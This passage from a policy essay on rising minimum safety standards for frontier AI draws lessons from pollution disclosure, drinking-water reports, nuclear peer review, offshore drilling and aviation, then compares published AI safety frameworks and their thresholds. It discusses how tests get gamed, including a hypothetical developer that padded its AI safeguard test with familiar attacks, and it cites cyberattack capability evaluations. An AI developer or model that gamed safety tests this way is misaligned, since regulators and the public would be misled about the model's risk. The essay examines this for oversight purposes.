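They also used Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. If the first digits of the monitors' readings follow a similar declining pattern, those of the emissions that plants report should too. People who guess or invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern.

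Neither test can prove that a particular plant misreported its emissions. A monitor also picks up pollution from other sources, and a plant that rounds its estimates can depart from the pattern without lying. Other evidence is more reassuring. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied a similar test to lead data from before and after a change in regulation. A more recent test of data on releases and disposals found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation.

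Even if most reports are accurate, a regulator running a rolling standard should check the leader's figures most carefully. An impressive result is more likely than an ordinary one to contain an error in the firm's favor, and a regulator that relied on such a result might set a minimum that nobody has achieved.

### The inventory as a benchmark

Karkkainen, the legal scholar who applied penalty defaults to environmental law, interprets the inventory as a system of performance benchmarking. On this view, much of its value comes from a common unit. Each plant reports pounds of a named chemical per year, so managers, regulators and neighbours can compare it with its competitors, other plants in the same company and its own past.

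This could be useful where ordinary limits work badly. Karkkainen (2008), in *Breaking the Information Bottleneck*, notes that conventional regulation had not been very effective against run-off from farms and towns or small-volume but potentially high-impact pollution.

Managers may not have known how much their plants were releasing, so benchmarking could also explain the effect of disclosure without pressure from neighbours or investors. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as the goal when a rule is meant to inform the public, but they count the rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers notice a problem and change what they do.

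Totals in pounds can mislead even though every plant uses the same unit, because a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A plant could lower its total by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a much more dangerous one. A plant can also stop reporting a chemical once it cuts its use from just above the reporting threshold to just below it, which looks like a fall to zero. Frontier developers lack even a common unit, since each chooses its own tests.

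### State planning laws

Fourteen states, including Massachusetts, adopted management-based rules in the 1990s that required plants to plan for their toxic chemicals. This allowed researchers to compare plants in those states with plants in the rest of the country. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether those under the new rules improved more than those elsewhere.

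Suppose, for illustration, that average releases fall from 100 tons to 70 in states with planning laws and from 100 to 80 in other states. The 20-ton fall in the other states is an estimate of what would have happened without the laws, so the laws' estimated effect is the other 10 tons of the 30-ton fall.

Bennear found that total pounds released fell more at plants under planning laws than at plants in states without them. Plants under the laws were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of capturing it afterwards. This comparison is much better evidence than the national trend, because a recession or a new federal rule would usually affect both groups. The main weakness is that states chose whether to pass the laws. If voters in the states that passed them were also becoming less tolerant of pollution, plants there might have improved faster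 anyway.

The results also depend on the inventory's self-reported figures, which could be biased in either direction. A plant that studies its chemicals properly for the first time may discover releases it had missed. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports.

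*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* gives a rough idea of the size of such effects. It followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated the effect of federal and state pollution-prevention programmes from differences in when they began. The programmes reduced toxic releases by 11 to 15 per cent. They were a broader group than the laws Bennear studied, and many were voluntary, so the figure is not an estimate of what a planning requirement achieves.

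Planning may not keep producing reductions at the same rate. When a plant writes its first plan, it will probably find easy fixes, such as a leaking valve or an unnecessary solvent. By the fifth plan, the easy reductions are gone. A rising minimum standard might then produce reductions that another round of planning could not, provided they are still technically possible.

### When planning rules should work

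In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a duty to plan is enough only if firms profit from acting on what they find. This helps explain why a law that never made anyone carry out a plan could still reduce pollution. Toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so some plants would save money by using less of them.

When a plan is costly to carry out, the regulator has to enforce it, which can discourage firms from planning. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm has a 10 per cent chance of discovering something that would earn it $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to the firm, before the cost of the plan itself. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the firm will discover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will make it spend $2 million on that measure, the expected value becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000, and a firm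 that would have planned voluntarily now prefers not to.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to plan, but a developer can still plan superficially. To prevent this, officials need to judge the quality of the analysis, and the early record from American food safety is discouraging. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors about once a year and looked at one product line each time. In about half of these inspections, the line was not running, so the inspector could only read paperwork. Three years after the rule requiring fish processors to plan took effect, most still had plans that did not comply.

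Regulators had been inspecting the meat and poultry industry for most of a century, and the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant all the time. Here too, the inspectors could only check whether a plant was following its plan. They lacked the expertise to assess whether the plan's design was adequate, and officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years.

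Plans may also work better when firms fear the consequences if the plans fail. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* suggests that fear of sanctions may be a key reason firms develop environmental management systems and use them well. It recommends using these systems to complement ordinary regulation until there are reliable measures of performance. Plants in the planning states were also subject to ordinary regulation, in the form of federal pollution limits. AI developers in California and New York face no comparable limits on catastrophic risk.

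### Reports to drinking-water customers

Drinking water provides the strongest evidence that disclosure itself can change behaviour. In 1996 Congress required local water systems to send or show their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998) put the requirement into effect and said the reports would help customers make health decisions.

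How a water system must disclose its report depends on how many people it serves. Systems with up to 500 customers only have to provide the report on request. Larger ones have to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to put it online. These cut-offs let researchers compare systems with different duties in the same years.

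Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports to customers reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent at larger utilities. The Transparency Policy Project puts the reduction in severe health violations at 40 to 57 per cent. But the study covered only one state and had too few systems of each size to separate the effects of the different disclosure methods.

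Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, therefore extended the work to 46,900 water systems nationwide from 1990 to 2001. They paired each system that had to publish reports with a smaller one in the same region that had a similar record, ownership type and water source. They compared how violations changed after 1998, the first year the reports covered.

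The duty to publish reduced health-based violations by 0.039 per system per year, a fall of 33 per cent from an average of 0.119. For a typical system, that meant one fewer violation every 26 years. The effect appeared at once and lasted until the data ended in 2001. Repeating the analysis with false start dates of 1994, 1995, 1996 and 1997 showed no effect for any of them.

Baker and colleagues found no clear national effect from the extra duty to mail reports when they compared systems on either side of the mailing cut-off, which is surprising given the Massachusetts result. When they combined all the cut-offs in one model, they found a further reduction from mailing but none from posting online. They conclude that disclosing at all probably mattered more than the method.

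They also doubt that public pressure was the main cause, because almost every water system is a local monopoly and the effect did not clearly depend on customers' income, race or politics. They think operators probably learned from preparing the reports and improved their processes, although the study had no data on those processes. If so, a transparency report could make an AI developer safer even if few outsiders read it. But the water operators had an advantage, because they were reporting failures against federal limits and usually had known ways to fix them.

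The 33 per cent figure has weaknesses too. When the researchers excluded systems with more than 10,000 customers and used their preferred control for size, they could no longer detect an effect. Larger systems may therefore have produced most of the improvement. The data were also incomplete. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76 per cent of health-based violations to the EPA, but only about 16 per cent of failures to monitor or report. Random omissions would mostly make an effect harder to detect, but omissions that varied with a system's size could have biased the estimate.

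### How water systems gamed their tests

A water system can avoid a violation by cleaning its water or by changing how it tests for contamination. In a 2009 study cited by Baker and colleagues, Bennear and her co-authors spent a year collecting paper records from the regional offices of Massachusetts's environmental regulator. The study found evidence that water systems had sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations.

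For example, suppose a water system breaks the rules if more than 5 per cent of its samples in a month contain bacteria. The operator takes 40 samples and finds bacteria in three, or 7.5 per cent. If it then takes another 20 samples from pipes it knows are clean, the result is three in 60, which is exactly 5 per cent. The operator has reported only true numbers and has no violation to disclose, but the water is no cleaner.

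Developer A, in the earlier example, padded its test with familiar attacks in much the same way. The Massachusetts case also shows that gaming can be hard to detect. The national database recorded only violations, so Baker and colleagues could check for strategic sampling only by going through paper files for more than 46,000 systems.

Water suppliers could also game the rules by adding more disinfectant, which kills the microbes customers worry about but creates by-products that may cause cancer over many years. Violations of the by-product standard did not rise as microbial violations fell, but this is only partly reassuring because such violations were rare and some by-products had no federal limit until 2002. Earlier research on wastewater plants found little evidence of gaming, so the practice is not universal.

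### What AI regulators would be missing

The table lists the features that made these studies possible and compares them with frontier AI.

| Feature | Toxic chemicals and drinking water | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent outcomes | Health-based violations in 6.9 per cent of the yearly records for water systems | No catastrophes to count, though test failures and smaller incidents are more common |
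| A common measure | Pounds of a chemical, or violations of a federal standard | Different tests and thresholds at each company |
| Many similar organisations | About 31,000 plants and 46,900 water systems | About a dozen companies with published or announced frameworks |
| A comparison group | Plants in other states, or smaller water systems | Few similar developers outside the laws |
| Earlier records | Eight years of violations before the first water reports | A few years of voluntary reports in different formats |
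| An independent check | Air monitors and state files | Outside testers, who often need the developer's permission |

The small number of developers would make a law's effect hard to detect even if serious failures were fairly common. Suppose that each of 12 developers had 0.119 serious failures a year, the average violation rate at water systems that had to publish. Together they would have about seven in five years. A law as effective as the water reports would cut that to about five, but if the law did nothing, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer. Among the roughly 21,000 water systems that had to publish, the same proportional effect adds up to about 3,300 fewer violations in four years, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

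A comparison group will also be difficult to find. SB 53 has a revenue cut-off of $500 million, much as the water rule had a cut-off of 500 customers, but there may be only one or two frontier developers just below it. A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe cannot serve as an unregulated comparison for any of them.

Regulators could do more about the lack of a common measure. A single model can face thousands of attacks in a week, so a shared test could produce plenty of data about safeguards even with only a dozen firms.

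## Case histories from nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation

Meltdowns, offshore blowouts and airliner crashes are too rare for the kind of study researchers have done on factories and water systems. In all three industries, companies write some of their own standards or check some of their own work, as AI developers do. The record of American nuclear power suggests that standards can rise without public disclosure if experts compare the companies and a regulator can punish the worst of them. In American offshore drilling and in the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, regulators relied too heavily on the companies' judgement.

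| | Who set the standard | Who saw the results | What pushed weak firms to improve | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power after 1979 | An industry institute, above the legal minimum | The institute, chief executives and the insurer; the regulator in part | Peer pressure, insurance and the threat of closure | A near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002 |
| British drilling after 1988 | Each operator, in a safety case | The regulator | The regulator could reject the safety case | Safety cases can become paperwork |
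| Norwegian drilling | The regulator set aims and operators chose the means | The regulator; the public saw industry-wide trends | Liability and pressure from the regulator | Similar near misses in 2004 and 2010 |
| US drilling before 2010 | Mostly the industry's trade association | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little | Deepwater Horizon |
| US airline operations | The aviation regulator | Airlines, unions and the regulator | The regulator could impose a remedy | Reports cover flying better than design |
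| US aircraft design | The aviation regulator, with company engineers checking compliance | The manufacturer, and the regulator in part | The regulator could refuse approval | The 737 MAX crashes |

### How nuclear operators grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did very little harm to anyone's health, but it stopped the industry's growth for decades. A presidential commission called for strict rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. INPO's criteria were nevertheless broader than the NRC's rules and, as GAO noted, sought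 performance above the legal minimum.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because the commission wanted a similar body for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors on each team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often can't do.

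INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at the dinner.

The grades also affected insurance. Nuclear operators insure their plants through a company they jointly own. The company could view INPO's grades but not copy them, and it charged lower premiums for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

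INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which arranged more inspections and sent letters about its concerns. These prompted the NRC to order a shutdown in 1987. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied the expertise and peer pressure, but the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to, more than two years after the first reports.

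Over three decades, emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the commission reported that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes that INPO brought the worst plants closer to the best, which is what a rising minimum standard should do. But he attributes much of the increase in plants' output in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. Federal safety reforms after 1979 also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

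INPO is still the best evidence that standards can rise without public disclosure. It showed the public almost nothing, but it showed every chief executive how the other companies had done. The executives had unusual reasons to use that information well. Most utilities were then regional monopolies, so they could help a weak one without losing customers, and another meltdown anywhere might have closed them all. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how the industry united against the threat from its own unsafe utilities. AI developers compete for the same customers, and it is not clear that a disaster at one would ruin the rest.

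Secrecy also had drawbacks. GAO found that the NRC had occasionally not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones. The group concluded that INPO had found problems the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

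Peer review also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner layer. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer, writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He says managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had inspected the plant regularly but had not stopped them.

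The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, may now do less. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reports that NRC officials proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, which would leave more of the checking to the industry. One NRC employee told her that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency will remain independent. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), he also plans to apply INPO's principles of continuous improvement to the agency. INPO's record will look more impressive if peer review keeps working with a weaker regulator behind it, but it could take decades to find out whether it does.

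### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

In 1988, explosions on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain then moved away from uniform, detailed rules. Each operator must instead submit a "safety case" for each installation and update it every five years (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, *Regulation under Uncertainty*, 2015).

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. An operator might argue that a gas leak in the compressor room would not kill anyone in the living quarters because valves would cut off the gas within 30 seconds, a fire wall would hold for two hours, and the crew could leave within one hour. The evidence would include valve tests, the wall's certificate and records of evacuation drills. An official can then question each step, for example by asking whether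 anyone has tested the valves in freezing weather.

British offshore operators cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts their safety case, so officials have to judge whether it is adequate. California and New York have no equivalent step for AI frameworks.

Critics usually say that safety cases turn into paperwork. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what the company already believed. Engineers also complain of "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens again after approval. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that such an old and familiar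 aircraft must be safe.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks, and Feakins and colleagues see a risk of paper safety there too. Researchers working on AI safety cases often start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the safety case for an engine also rests on engineers' design decisions, and work on the case continues until the engine goes out of service.

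Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards, since a good case should change with the system and its setting. This is a problem for a rolling standard, because a regulator can't easily rank two offshore platforms that face different hazards. The regulator could still compare how well their common parts perform, such as how quickly their valves close, and set a minimum for each.

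### Norway's near misses

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority says what equipment must achieve and leaves operators to decide how. It refuses to endorse specific solutions so that operators keep looking for better ones, and they are liable if something goes wrong. Workers can stop a job that puts them in immediate danger. Since 2001 the authority has published an annual report on risk across the industry, with indicators such as the number of gas leaks. When Sabel and colleagues wrote in 2015, Norway had not had a rig disaster since 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland capsized and killed 123 people.

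They nevertheless argue that the system had failed to learn. In May 2010 gas rose to a platform in the Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. Very similar failures to share information had led to another near miss, on the Snorre A platform in 2004. The regulator had dealt with each operator separately and done little to help them learn from each other.

It had also relied heavily on calculations based on past failure rates, and those rates depend on which past cases count as similar. The Gulf of Mexico had 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 were the hot, high-pressure kind that Deepwater Horizon was drilling. One blowout could therefore mean a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41.

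Norway's oil and gas trade association had more success with leaks. It and the main operators studied 33 leaks from 2008 to 2012 and found that people working on equipment had caused 60 per cent of them and equipment failure 20 per cent. Most of the faulty work came from mistakes in preparing the job, such as using an out-of-date drawing. A group of companies turned the findings into a best-practice guide, and the regulator gave it some official weight by referring to it.

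This is much of what a regulator would need for a rolling standard, but participation was voluntary. Some companies would not let their managers discuss incidents with other firms because they worried about their reputation or trade secrets. The gap between the best and worst companies had also widened. The environmental group Bellona complains instead that the authority is too indulgent towards the industry and too small for all the audits it has to do.

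### American drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote many of the technical standards for offshore drilling, which the US Department of the Interior adopted as regulations. API was also the industry's main lobbying group. One industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach, which is the opposite of a rolling standard.

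On 20 April 2010 a BP well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig, and 11 people died. Federal rules at the time had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or for an important pressure test of its integrity. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, cement that the contractor Halliburton had prepared for the well repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that Halliburton objected that the commission investigating the spill had selectively omitted information the company had provided.

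Companies in the Gulf of Mexico reported losing control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009, so regulators knew that smaller failures were common. But the American Petroleum Institute (API) opposed changes to the reporting rules that would have helped to identify risks. It also resisted for years a requirement that every company have a full safety-management system, although many of the same companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea.

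The disaster prompted the Interior Department to impose that requirement a few months later. The new rule incorporated a voluntary standard that API had recommended in 1993, making it a legal minimum 17 years later.

From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and safety culture matter, since many of the same companies operated in both places. However, most workplace deaths are not caused by blowouts, so a low injury rate does not necessarily mean a low risk of a blowout. BP said in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent in a decade, but an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people during that time. An AI developer could make the same mistake by measuring how often its model gives rude answers when the real danger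 is that the model could help someone with a pathogen.

The commission recommended an institute like INPO for the oil industry, separate from API. It recognised that organising one would be harder than in nuclear power, because oil companies varied more, feared antitrust claims and might not want to show competitors their technology. AI developers would have similar worries. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API rejected the commission's criticism of the whole industry and was developing its own safety programme.

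### Aviation's confidential reports and the 737 MAX

Learning from small failures depends on people being willing to report them. A few weeks before the blowout, the rig's owner, Transocean, surveyed its crews. About 46 per cent of those surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

American aviation has tried to remove that fear. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, removed the names and shared the lessons. In 1997 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the airlines added a reporting programme within each company. Sabel and colleagues explain that airline employees receive lenient treatment in return for reporting breaches of procedure that probably nobody else would have noticed. A committee representing the airline, the union and the FAA then tries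 to agree on a remedy. If it can't, the FAA decides.

Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have pooled reports and flight data without identifying which airline they came from. A small airline can therefore learn about a hazard it might not encounter itself for years. But the anonymous data, like METR's industry-wide reports on AI developers, don't show who did best, so they are more useful for spreading warnings than for setting a minimum standard.

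Protected reporting is also better at finding mistakes in flying than mistakes in design. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. The pilots' manual did not mention this software, so pilots could hardly report a weakness in it. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Most regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

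The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's engineers. Regulators make such arrangements because manufacturers have more experts than the government can afford. But Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that its engineers' dual role created conflicts of interest.

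INPO also used inspectors from the industry, but it never let them inspect their own company. An engineer from another utility had a reason to find problems, because an accident at the plant would hurt the whole industry. A Boeing engineer who found a problem could delay a product that the company badly wanted to sell. Verifiers chosen by AI developers could face a milder version of the same conflict.

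### A dispute over cooperation

*Regulation under Uncertainty* draws on all three industries to argue that making companies plan is not enough. Sabel and colleagues cite Bennear's research on state pollution laws, which by their account found a 30 per cent reduction in toxic releases that lasted only six years. They want regulators to build systems that record small failures, trace their causes, warn other companies and make sure those companies respond.

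They also reject the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are closely connected. Nuclear power was his main example, and they consider its record remarkably good.

The legal scholar Rena Steinzor, whom they cite as an opponent, regards this kind of cooperation as handing public authority to private companies. Fukushima, where three Japanese reactors melted down in 2011, shows why the disagreement matters. Sabel and colleagues blame a failure to design the plant for a tsunami rather than the complexity of nuclear power. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, drew a different lesson in her interview with Nilsen, who describes years of collusion between the government and the operator, including self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. Both explanations could be true, since a more independent regulator might have demanded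 better protection against a tsunami. If so, Fukushima is a warning about cooperative regulation even though it doesn't support Perrow's theory.

### Limits of the comparison

As with AI releases, a long record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In 1996, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the campaign group POGO's attack on the NRC, quoted a statement that the agency itself saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within 20 years. No such accident happened, but there was about an even chance of that even if the estimate was right. By the rule of three, 47 years without another American meltdown are still compatible with a true rate of one every 16 years.

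Writers also choose their cases after they know the outcome. They study INPO because no meltdown followed its founding, and API's standards because of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Other industries may have had equally weak standards and been lucky. In 2011 the commission that investigated the blowout praised the FAA's use of company engineers, including Boeing's, as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. Few people would have chosen that example in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

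Finally, these methods developed around fairly stable technology. Sabel and colleagues note that American nuclear plants use very few types of reactor, almost all dating from before 1974. An inspector from one plant could therefore recognise most of what was happening at another, and a visit every two years was frequent enough. An AI developer may release several models in two years, with abilities that no inspector has seen before.

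## Comparative studies of published AI safety frameworks

The published frameworks contain few of the comparable goals and measures that a rolling standard needs. Researchers who compared them found similar headings in most of them. Under those headings, however, companies word their thresholds differently, measure from different baselines and give very few numbers, so nobody could yet rank their safety targets from the documents alone.

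### What the frameworks have in common

In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, which matches Bengio and colleagues' count of at least twelve adopters. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and plans for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when they will test, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven intend to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

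A count like this shows which subjects companies address, but not how. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies differ in how they define risk levels, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some would delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause its development.

The plans for updating matter most for a rolling standard. METR counts a company as having such a plan if it intends to revise its framework periodically and explains how. The new version need not be stricter, and the company need not consider what its competitors have achieved. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, contrast this with international risk-management standards, under which an organisation should keep improving the adequacy and effectiveness of its system as well as updating it.

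Some important developers have no published framework to compare. Four of the nine leading companies covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had not published one by June 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai).

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

The table paraphrases three of the thresholds that METR quotes. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR used.

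| Company and level | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and use it | Nothing specified in the threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
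| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Having no generative AI |

In the hypothetical pathogen test, seven of 30 volunteers succeeded with the model's help, and one of 30 succeeded with a search engine. It is hard to tell whether this result would cross any of the three thresholds.

Anthropic's threshold concerns people with some technical background, but the volunteers had no laboratory training. Even with volunteers who had that background, someone would have to decide whether a rise from 3 to 23 per cent counts as "significantly" helping them. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but the control group used current search engines, which often show AI-written answers. The control group may therefore have done better than people could have in 2021, which would make the model's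 effect look smaller. Google DeepMind would also need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do.

Companies also use the same label for different levels of capability. At Microsoft, a model is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out all the laboratory work without human intervention. A model that helped untrained people make a known pathogen could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and probably only High at OpenAI.

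A regulator could solve this by specifying the volunteers, the control group's tools and the success rate that triggers extra safeguards. But that would create a new threshold, because the existing ones do not contain enough information to convert one into another.

### A common scale for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried this conversion for cyberattacks. They found no cyber threshold in Anthropic's current policy. They think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do and Google DeepMind by how much harm would follow. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

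The proposed common unit is the harm a model is expected to add each year. For each kind of attack, this equals the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success, minus the harm that would have happened without AI.

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of one kind each year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model increases the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the expected harm rises to $360 million, so the model has added $160 million.

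The calculation is simple, but its inputs are mostly guesses, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the values themselves for illustration. They estimated that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that basis, to keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to restrict access enough that the model caused only about 1.5 per cent of the harm it would cause if released publicly. Across the range of cybercrime estimates alone, that figure varies from 0.75 to 7.5 per cent. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to produce a number.

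Their other proposal is more practical because it does not depend on a dollar figure. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Models released up to February 2026 never finished the attack, but GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Each attempt must have the same computing budget, because otherwise a company could make its model look safer by giving it a smaller one. Raising the budget tenfold improved some models' performance by up to 59 per cent.

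The statistical rule they attach to this test is flawed. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky attempt cannot decide the result, but with the exact method they specify, one success is enough to put it above zero. Requiring it to be above 1 per cent would fix this, since a model would then need two successes in ten attempts.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

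The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the research non-profit SaferAI. It scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

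Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means that the company does not mention the subject, 50 means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means an exemplary one. A company scores higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider".

| Group of criteria | Best company | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
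| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The scores were low partly because the comparison was with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

Companies scored worst on finding risks that nobody has identified yet, where almost all got zero, and they also scored poorly on measures against losing control of a model. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. None set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through, so the frameworks contain no figures like the success rates of 2, 5 and 12 per cent that the hypothetical regulator compared.

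A few provisions are already comparable across frameworks. Naver plans to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Microsoft plans to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to security levels developed by RAND, a research institute, which other companies could use too. A regulator could now set minimums for evaluation frequency and security, but these would not set a minimum for how well a model resists misuse.

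The last column of the table resembles a rolling standard. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gives 54 per cent overall, three times the median. They argue that companies could reach this score by copying each other.

I think that is too optimistic in some cases. Amazon scored highest on protecting model weights, partly because it described encryption services it already runs as a cloud company. A small developer could copy that description much more easily than it could build the same security. The highest of twelve scores is also more likely to be one where the scorers were too generous. And where every company scores zero, matching the best practice requires no action.

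### One criterion in detail

Risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues first ask whether the company defines it, in words or numbers, for every risk it covers.

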